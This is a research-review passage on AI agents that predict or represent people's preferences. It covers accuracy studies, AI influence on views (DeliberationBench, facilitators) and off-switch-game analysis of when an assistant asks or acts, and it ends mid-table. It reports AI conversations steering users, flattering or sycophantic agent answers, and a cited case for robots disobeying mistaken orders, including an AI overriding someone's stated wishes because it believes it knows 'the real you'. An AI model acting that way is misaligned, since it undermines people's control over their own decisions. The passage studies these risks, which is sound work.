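For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model. The first version of the paper reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the model predicted people's answers correctly 85% as often as people gave the same answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Because people changed some of their answers, the model got fewer than 85% right.

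Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper to use a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report how often the model chose exactly the same answer as the person on 150 questions.

| Prediction method | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
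| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the scale of the original figure, the interviews now score 87% (69.4 divided by 79.5). But always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, would score 75%. Before the division, the interviews improved on that rule by about ten percentage points, and demographic details improved on it by about one.

More material also made the model rely less on its default picture of people. Park and colleagues compared its answers with the generic answers it gave when it had no information about anyone. With demographic details, the model's answers matched the generic ones 75% of the time and the person's own 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the generic ones 64% of the time and the person's own 73%.

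The extra material didn't help the model predict decisions about money. The participants played five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic details alone. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money is at stake. An assistant that has read Ruth's descriptions of herself as generous may still predict poorly how much she would give.

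*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from *digital twins*, which are language models given extensive information about a particular person. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, with questions such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Twins scored higher the closer their answers were to the person's. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin missed by a sixth of the scale and scored 0.833.

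The twins averaged 0.748. Models with only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, models with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The twins were only somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between their answers and people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the models with demographic facts. A correlation of 1 would mean a model tracked the differences between people perfectly, and 0 would mean it didn't track them at all.

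The 0.748 and Park's 72.8% aren't directly comparable, because only one of them gives credit for near misses. The two studies reached different conclusions about how much personal material helps, and the type of question may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about situations further from anything in the twins' material. A permanent handover to an AI is probably further still from anything in Ruth's messages.

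### Describing preferences or showing them

Ruth could give her assistant written instructions, or it could learn from her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these two approaches in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, a study of 267 Americans. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the choices or the instructions to predict the person's decisions on 13 new pairs.

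It predicted 74% of the decisions correctly from past choices, 71% from the person's written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the instructions. When Claude wrote instructions based on the same 13 choices, accuracy was 73%, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. The test was unusually favorable to past choices, though, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and Ruth has no record of 13 earlier handovers to draw on.

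A high score on this test can also mean that the agent repeats a person's mistakes. Some of the lotteries were versions of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the switch violates standard decision theory. An agent that predicts the switch scores well even if the person would reject it on reflection.

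The underlying language model also affects which evidence an agent follows. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a person's choices and their instructions. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If Ruth's message says to stop asking, but her record shows that she always reads the shelter's newsletter before giving, two assistants with the same information could treat her differently.

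Finally, people chose which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which isn't statistically distinguishable from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

### Whether the person can check the agent

Ruth is the obvious judge of an agent that represents her. Fell (2026) tested how well this kind of judging works in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, where 12 people in the UK helped build agents to represent their views on household energy. They filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered a few energy questions, and saw their agent's answers to the same questions. When the agent's answer was too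 far from theirs, Fell used their comments to revise the description and usually tried again.

Most of them were pleased. In a later survey, ten strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Their comments at the end of the interviews were a little less enthusiastic. Fell classed eight as positive, two as mid-range and two as critical.

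That later survey also contained new scenarios, which the agents answered separately. Some agents took the same side as their person throughout, and at least one took the opposite side almost every time. There was only one direct clash between strong support and strong opposition, but milder disagreement was common. The agents did best on questions where the people largely agreed with one another, so an agent could do well there without knowing much about its own person.

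The agents' answers were also more alike than the people's. People gave widely varying figures when asked how large a discount they wanted on surplus solar power from a local school, while the agents' figures stayed near the middle of the scale. Some people neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but no agent did, and the agents answered "strongly" more often. The agents' arguments cited principles such as choice and transparency, while people mentioned their families and routines.

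One proposal would slow the charging of all electric cars when wind and solar power were scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favor. The people worried about needing their car urgently, while the agents wrote about managing the grid. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents had to guess, and they all guessed in the same direction, which nobody could have noticed from one agent's answers.

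Correcting an agent didn't always fix the problem either. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, but the agent supported them until Fell added the participant's view to its description. In the later survey, the agent opposed a related proposal on which the participant was neutral.

### How taking part could raise trust faster than accuracy

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The interview kept revising an agent until it gave a better answer, so most people left having just seen it succeed, without learning how it would do on other subjects. They could also see their own words in the description, which may have made general statements seem more personal than they were. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and horoscopes are a common example. People also tend to value things they helped to make. Some of the agents' answers were also wrong in a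 flattering way, showing more concern for others than the person had.

An agent and a person can also come to agree because the person changes their view, as happened in nine of the CPR decisions. One participant wanted cheap tariffs to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to shift their energy use, and the participant concluded that it had captured their view very cleverly. Another participant, who opposed automated control of appliances, realized from the agent's answer that they really objected to control by other companies. The first participant may have reflected or may simply have wanted to agree with a kinder answer, while the second seems to have reflected usefully. In both cases, the agent seems more accurate afterwards because the person's view, against which it is judged, has changed.

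The study supports this explanation only weakly. It had 12 participants, one model, one researcher who classified the comments, and no comparison group that received an agent without helping to build it. It shows that people can be satisfied with an inaccurate agent, but not that helping to build the agent caused the excess trust. Participants also rated their agents before seeing the agents' answers to the new scenarios, so they weren't overlooking evidence they had. Few had settled opinions about energy tariffs, so their own later answers were also an unreliable standard for judging the agents' accuracy.

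A larger study could randomly assign people either to build an agent with a researcher or to receive one built from the same information, then compare trust and accuracy. It could also show some participants answers from a stranger's agent. If they rated those answers nearly as highly as their own agent's, the Barnum effect would be a likely explanation.

Testing the assistant on a few of Ruth's real decisions would avoid some of these problems, if she decided before seeing its predictions. The test would have to include the kinds of decision she wants to hand over, because an assistant that can predict which savings account she prefers may not be able to predict which charities she would choose.

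### Taking part, being represented, or leaving it to one AI

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans tried being represented by an agent and compared it with the alternatives. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in one area of AI policy. For privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic.

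In *direct discussion*, the person debated the budget with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In the second process, an agent interviewed the person briefly and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four simulated ones.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with representation by agents at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representation by agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The fairness questions covered, for instance, whether a process was free of bias and whether the person had influenced the outcome. The 68% comes from the survey after each process, and the other two measures of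 satisfaction give lower shares. The table shows how far each process scored above the single AI, in standardized units.

| Measure | Direct discussion | Agent | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Satisfaction, after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

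The share of the gap that the agents recovered also depends on the two conditions being compared. The lower one, the single AI, was a weak alternative, and the agents would have recovered a smaller share against a better one. The upper one, direct discussion, meant typing messages to chatbots. People were evenly split when asked to compare having an agent with talking to other humans, though nobody in the study had tried the latter.

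Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, but given Fell's results, this is only weak evidence that the agents had. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between representation and direct discussion, so a more accurate agent might not close that gap. Some people complained that they had no agency after the short interview, which better predictions wouldn't change.

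### Influence that depends on the agent's manner

Even a perfectly accurate agent can be a poor representative if the rest of the group ignores it. Anthis and colleagues tested this in about 6,000 discussions in which simulated people gave their agents different instructions. They measured influence by how much the group's final budget overlapped with the one the simulated person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, a tenth of the budget is allocated differently and the overlap is 90%.

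Agents had more influence when they spoke later in each round, and when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state exact percentages. Telling them to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Gemini models, the average overlap was 75.0% with the budget of the person's own group and 68.8% with the budgets of groups where the person had no agent. Having an agent therefore added about six percentage points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, and every step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If those effects are steady across the whole range, going from 5 words to 100 adds about 3.4 points and going from the most cooperative setting to the least adds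 about 3.1, each roughly half the effect of having an agent.

Ruth might well ask her assistant to be brief and polite, and lose influence without knowing it. If everyone learned to ask for long-winded, stubborn agents, their advantage would presumably disappear and the discussions would get worse. About 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating such a process.

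### The thinking that a represented person misses

The participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process, which shows how far their own views moved. They changed their allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. The 1.5-point difference is statistically significant but small.

It probably understates what a represented person would miss in ordinary use. The participants answered an interviewer's questions and then followed their agent's discussion, rating it as it went along, so they read most of the arguments they would have met by taking part. Ruth would be on the ward instead of following the discussion. Some of the change in both figures may also be noise, since the study had no condition in which people simply answered the same questions again. If noise accounts for much of both figures, the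 two processes differed more in how much thinking they prompted than the averages suggest.

Moving further isn't necessarily better, because the other agents may have talked people into worse views. But if direct discussion changes what someone wants, an agent that faithfully defends their opening position represents the views of someone who hasn't had that discussion. They could be satisfied with the outcome and rate the process as fair without doing the thinking that would have changed their view.

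Anthis and colleagues gave their agents a limited way to deal with this. If the discussion refuted a person's reason for a belief, the agent could change the position it argued for, taking into account how readily that person changes their mind. It had to present the new position as what the person might think, and couldn't claim that they had actually changed their opinion or accept a proposal for them. This is extrapolation. The study could have partly tested it by comparing the agents' final positions with how the same people said afterwards they would now divide the money, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

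Suppose the animal shelter asks its regular donors whether to build more kennels or pay off a loan, and Ruth's assistant takes part for her. It knows that she dislikes debt, argues for paying off the loan, and gets a result she would accept. If she had gone herself, she might have heard that the shelter turns away a dozen dogs a week and decided she wanted the kennels. The assistant could tell her this in a summary, but she would still have to read it and think it over.

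## DeliberationBench and reflective dialogue: what happens when an assistant prompts real reflection

Ruth's assistant could have asked her about the kennels instead of arguing for the view it expected her to hold. She would have done the thinking herself, but the assistant would still have chosen the questions, the facts and their order. It could have opened with the dozen dogs the shelter turns away each week, or with the interest on the loan, and the order could have decided her answer.

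If the assistant mispredicts Ruth's view, she still holds that view and can object when she finds out. If a slanted conversation steers her, her view itself changes, so she may no longer object. An assistant that then follows her answer would seem to be doing what she wants.

### How a dialogue draws out someone's values

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tests a dialogue that helps people work out what they want from an AI agent. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent behaved respectfully in a simulated orchard, where four agents each own a quarter of the land and can pick apples or collect garbage. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident.

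The system groups similar examples of behavior and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person judges each example and explains why. GPT-3.5 then guesses which features the person relied on and suggests others. For instance, if someone objected only to trespassing, it might ask whether collecting garbage matters too. If this changes the person's mind, they revise their judgments.

Next, the system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify. If p₁ is the model's probability that the person would call an example respectful and p₀ the probability that they would call it disrespectful, its uncertainty is

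U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second. After that, the model judges new examples with the whole conversation in its prompt.

The researchers compared these judgments with labels that participants gave after the dialogue. They also tested a version with people's explanations but no dialogue about the guesses and alternatives, as well as small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person.

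| Method | Respectful agents | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The orchard figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue helped in both studies, but with nine participants the size of the second gain is very uncertain (95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points).

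Some of the gain may have come from the dialogue steering people toward definitions it had proposed. In interviews, several participants said they revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions. The version without reflection had to predict these people's new views from explanations of their old ones, while the full version had a record of the change. Steering is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the researchers report that the method also worked better for people whose opinions stayed fixed. Having participants also label some scenarios before the dialogue would show how much of the improvement came from understanding people's views rather than changing them.

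### Steering without a recommendation

An obvious safeguard is to forbid the assistant to recommend anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether conversations under such a rule still change what people prioritize. The 200 American participants each wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a man must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wants to live.

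After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well each of 19 short descriptions of a person's values fitted them. The researchers calculated how much more importance people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others.

Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as thinking partners and not to advocate any values or settle the dilemma. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

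The measure of influence is the change in the conversation group minus the change in the reading group. If the conversation group's score rose by 0.3 and the reading group's fell by 0.1, the effect would be 0.4. The actual effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal values, depending on the model. By the third dilemma, they had shrunk to nearly zero.

All three models moved people in the same direction, and participants' opinions of their assistant didn't predict how far they moved. But the study had no group that talked to another person, so the shift may have come from talking through a dilemma rather than from anything particular to language models. Rahman and colleagues also didn't score which option the advice favored, and a change in reported values doesn't always change a decision.

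A temporary shift could still affect Ruth permanently. If she confirmed an irreversible handover at the end of such a conversation, she would be deciding while the shift was strongest.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured influence on decisions about real donations. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 at stake. Each group had three five-minute discussions, each about a different set of three charities. The first experiment compared three models as facilitators. The second compared Gemini as a facilitator, under two different sets of instructions, with no facilitator.

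The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. A shift of that size in Ruth's yearly giving would move $275 from one charity to another. The 5.5-point shift is the largest effect from an exploratory analysis, so it may overstate how much a typical charity would gain or lose.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, most often because it seemed inclusive, although measures of who took part did not improve. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the allocations. Ruth's satisfaction with a conversation would therefore be poor evidence that the assistant hadn't steered her.

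### Steering how people think

An assistant can also favor a way of reasoning without favoring a conclusion. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to change jobs, marry or have a child. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered at least ten questions from one of two agents. Both agents used the same language model and were meant to help people combine "head, heart, and gut".

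The baseline agent worked only from written instructions to stay neutral and introduce no new viewpoints. The other agent, Reflecti-Mate, also kept a record of each person's thoughts, sorted into internal (such as feelings and values), external (such as money or other people's needs), and based on experience. It then asked about a neglected category or followed up on a thought the person hadn't developed much.

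With the baseline agent, people used more analytical language, whether they had started out reserved, emotional or intuitive. With Reflecti-Mate, analytical language hardly changed, and people used the three kinds of language in more equal amounts. In that group, 72% agreed that the agent's questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% in the baseline group. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how many thought the questions had helped them elaborate (72% and 79%).

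These results show that neutral instructions don't guarantee a neutral effect on how people express their reasoning. They are weaker evidence that Reflecti-Mate improved the reasoning, because the researchers only counted types of words, treating past-tense verbs, for example, as a sign of intuition. Reflecti-Mate's prepared questions also included "what does your heart want?", which would draw emotional words from almost anyone. The study didn't examine what people decided or whether they were later glad of it.

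The results for people who started out emotional or intuitive need particular caution because Tarvirdians and colleagues grouped people by their first reflection. Someone who used unusually emotional language once would probably use less of it the next time, whatever the agent asked. Ruth's assistant would face a similar problem if it judged her usual way of thinking from one message she sent after a night shift.

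### Deliberative polls as a standard for influence

If prompting inevitably influences people, developers need a way to tell good influence from bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll, the method South Korea used for the Shin-Kori reactors. Scoring assistants on how little they change people's minds wouldn't work, because an assistant could score well by withholding useful facts.

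DeliberationBench uses the results of four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants in all and covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot design. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each of them one of twelve topics and one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters were to discuss their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked to the model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

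The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one reported that the model had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about American politics and 1.30 on those about chatbots, though some of that movement would probably have occurred if people had answered twice without a discussion.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). Chance alone would rarely produce such associations, but the p-values don't measure their strength. The paper gives the correlations only in its figures, and the researchers expect them to understate the true association because both sets of changes are noisy.

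The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so the researchers conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. They are probably right, but the control group was only a third as large, so an association of the same size would have been harder to detect there. Comparing the two groups' correlations directly would be stronger evidence.

Deliberation in the polls narrowed the spread of people's views, reducing the standard deviation of their ratings by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The increase was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations.

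Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that sycophancy may be responsible. A model that encourages whoever it talks to could move a supporter from 7 to 8 and an opponent from 3 to 2, whereas a person who disagrees would push back. More agreement isn't necessarily better. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that measures of polarization overlook whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If two people swapped sides after hearing each other out, the spread of opinion would stay the same.

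The six models had similar effects. Across the twelve topics, the only significant difference between them was on emissions targets, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences. If the models do influence people similarly, users are somewhat less exposed to the quirks of a single company's model, but any error the models share would affect nearly everyone. Participants did rate the models' conversations differently, scoring GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, so once again people's impressions of a conversation did not reliably indicate how much it influenced them.

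### Why a high score isn't the goal

A correlation compares the pattern of changes across proposals. It doesn't show whether the changes have the same size, or even the same direction. Suppose a poll and an AI produced the following average changes on three proposals.

| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change after AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| B | 0 | +1.0 |
| C | +0.4 | +1.4 |

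The correlation is 1, because the AI's effect is always the poll's effect plus one point. Yet the AI increased support for proposal A, which deliberation reduced, and it moved people much further on average.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, their account of the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, but they don't think a correlation of 1 is ideal. A model might move people in the right direction with bad arguments or by presenting only one side. A different random sample of citizens might also have reached different conclusions in the original poll. And a model could have better information than the poll's participants, in which case disagreeing with the poll would be an improvement.

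Using the score as a training target would make these problems worse. Developers could raise it by teaching a model to push people toward the polls' results, without helping anyone think. A negative correlation is more useful, as a warning. If a model regularly moves people away from the views people reach through deliberation, someone should find out why, even if the model turns out to be right.

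Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen new models with simulated users because human experiments are too slow and expensive to repeat for each one. They intend to validate the simulation against their experimental data first, then run a human study only when the simulation produces an unusual result.

That validation matters a lot because simulated citizens matched the real Shin-Kori panel poorly. The most worrying failure would be a model that steers real people badly but affects simulated people normally, because the plan wouldn't trigger a human study. Developers could estimate how often this happens by also testing a few randomly chosen models that passed the screening with real people.

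Even a reliable DeliberationBench would cover only part of what Ruth needs. It measures a model's average influence on public questions, and no panel of citizens has deliberated about her savings, so a model could pass the benchmark and still talk her out of supporting the shelter.

### Time, fatigue and shallow answers

The reflective dialogues averaged 16 minutes in the orchard study and 18 in the self-driving car study. One 16-minute dialogue a week would take Ruth about 14 hours a year.

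Asking for plain judgments can be a better use of that time. At the pace participants worked, labeling 30 scenarios would have taken about eight minutes in the orchard study and seven in the car study. In the car study, a small network using those labels predicted a person's decisions with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% after the much longer dialogue. In the orchard study, where people disagreed more about what respect means, the dialogue did better. By the same reasoning, Ruth's assistant might learn which savings accounts she prefers from a few quick choices and keep longer conversations for her giving.

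Some people also dislike being asked questions. In the *Reflecti-Mate* study, ten participants complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had expected advice. Ruth has asked for no more questions, so she would probably be less patient than volunteers who signed up to reflect.

An impatient person can end the conversation by agreeing with whatever the assistant suggests. Reflecti-Mate asks less about thoughts that have drawn only brief replies, which avoids nagging but may drop a subject that someone finds painful or hard to put into words. Only seven of the 21 participants in the orchard study and one of the nine in the car study went back to revise their judgments. The others may have had settled views or wanted to finish. Most of these studies used a single session, so they provide little evidence about how the quality of answers would change over months of regular questions.

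### Whether reflective answers last

If reflection helps people discover what they really want, their answers afterwards should be more stable than their first ones. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* cites consumer research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs or other perspectives led to more stable preferences. Neither of its own studies tested this, because participants didn't answer the same questions again weeks later. *Reflecti-Mate* and *DeliberationBench* didn't include a later retest either.

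The shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment faded, which suggests that some effects of a conversation disappear within minutes. But each dilemma was different, and the researchers measured general values, so someone's opinion about the job offer might have lasted even after their values returned to normal.

Lasting effects don't prove good reflection either. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks. A stable answer can also come from habit. Ruth has supported the same shelter for ten years and may never have reconsidered it.

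A better test would randomly assign people to answer a question immediately, after thinking alone, or after a dialogue, and ask all of them again a month later. Retests by Park and colleagues showed that first answers are already fairly stable on some subjects, so answers given after reflection would have to be more stable than immediate answers to the same questions. The test could also assign people to one of two assistants, one that opens the dialogue with the case for change and one that opens with the case against. If people's answers were stable but depended on which assistant they had talked to, the dialogue would have steered them into lasting opinions.

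## A request to hand over decisions for good: when to predict and when to ask

Ruth's assistant could carry out her request tonight, leave her accounts as they are, or ask her to think about it first. The best choice depends on how likely she is to endorse a permanent handover on reflection, how much she would lose from a handover she wouldn't endorse, and how much being asked would bother her.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

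Let p be the probability that Ruth would endorse the handover on reflection. If she would, carrying it out gains her G, and if she wouldn't, it loses her L. Asking costs c in time and irritation, and leaving everything as it is counts as 0. Assume for now that she answers a question exactly as she would after reflecting. On average, acting and asking are then worth

Acting: pG − (1 − p)L

Asking: pG − c

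Both include pG because, whether or not she is asked first, Ruth gets the benefit of a handover she would endorse. So if acting is better than doing nothing, asking is better than acting when (1 − p)L is greater than c.

Suppose G = 10, L = 40 and c = 1. The loss is large because a permanent handover is hard to undo.

| p | Acting | Asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 − 1 = 8 | Ask |
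| 0.98 | 9.8 − 0.8 = 9 | 9.8 − 1 = 8.8 | Act |

Acting without asking and asking first are equally good at p = 0.975. Acting is better than doing nothing only if p is above 0.8, but asking is worthwhile from 0.1 upwards, because Ruth might say yes. Below 0.1, doing nothing is the best option on these numbers, but the assistant would still owe Ruth an explanation because she made a request about her own money.

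Suppose the assistant estimates p at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.90. It acts without asking, expecting Ruth to come out 0.2 ahead, but on average she ends up 3 behind. Over 100 such requests, it would expect two people to get a handover they wouldn't endorse, but ten would. If it instead estimates 0.90 when the true figure is 0.98, it asks an unnecessary question and Ruth loses only 0.2. An assistant that can't tell which of the two figures is right should use their average, 0.94, and ask.

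A fixed rule such as "act when 90% sure" would not account for what is at stake. If Ruth could easily undo the handover and L were only 4, the assistant could act at any p above 0.75. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that does account for the stakes, in which an agent asks only if the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds the user's effort. The tasks included guessing an animal, where a correct answer scored 1, and diagnosing an illness, where it scored 10. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But all the tasks had a correct answer or a known scoring rule, which Ruth's decision lacks.

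The downside of asking her a question also depends on what else needs her attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that rely on the same person for answers, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search old records for a missing preference, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask. No rule that considers each task separately is always best, because a question that an agent could have answered by searching may delay one that only the person can answer. An agent with other work to do can sometimes benefit from asking earlier, since the person can answer while it works.

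Ruth's assistant could send its question about her giving on Friday, compare savings accounts in the meantime, and read her answer on Sunday. If the burden of answering is 5 after a night shift and 0.5 on a free day, then at p = 0.90 asking her to answer tonight is worth 4, acting tonight without asking is worth 5, and letting her answer on Sunday is worth 8.5, minus whatever she loses by waiting two days. Waiting is the best option if that loss is less than 3.5.

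### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a similar choice to learn when a machine would let a person turn it off. A robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow or reject it. The robot wants to benefit the person but doesn't know whether U is positive. A rational person allows the action only if it would benefit them, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones.

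The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is the probability that the action is good times its average benefit if good, and the second is the probability that it is bad times its average harm if bad. For Ruth at p = 0.90, the terms are 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.1 × 40 = 4, so Δ is 4. Subtracting the burden of asking leaves 3, the difference between 8 and 5 in the table. At p = 0.98, Δ is 0.8, which is less than the burden of asking.

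Waiting carries no penalty in the original game, so Δ is never negative and even a very confident robot loses nothing by letting a rational person decide. But Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if communication carries any penalty, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. An assistant that predicts a single verdict for Ruth and treats it as certain is such a machine. It has set p to 1, so (1 − p)L is 0 and it never has a reason to ask her.

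The result also weakens when people make mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The more often a person makes mistakes, and the more certain the robot is, the less it gains by deferring. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 error-prone choices and then decided whether to defer. A version that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

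Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a more direct case for prediction in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They prove that when a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences does better than one that always obeys. The proof assumes the robot has an accurate model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than an obedient one. For example, an assistant whose model of giving included lives saved but not loyalty would treat Ruth's support for the shelter as a mistake to correct. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to, which is usually the safer error.

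Her objections might not help, either. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, which examines the assumptions behind the off-switch result, gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are biased against admitting to plain tastes, because it believes it knows "the real you".

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a woman who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

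| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. This is better only because she and the assistant can't tell each other what they know. Garber and colleagues prove that if one of them can communicate everything they have observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Ruth's assistant can explain to her what a handover covers and how hard it would be to undo. If it knows more than she does, it should usually include what it knows in the question.

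### When Ruth answers without reflecting

Ruth's answer may differ from the one she would reach on reflection. If it differs with probability e, whichever verdict she would reach, asking is worth

p(1 − e)G − (1 − p)eL − c

The table uses p = 0.90, where acting without asking is worth 5. In the fourth row she errs in only one direction, so the value is pG − (1 − p)L − c.

| How Ruth answers | Cost of asking | Value of asking |
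|---|---|---|
| As she would on reflection | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 1 | 5.4 |
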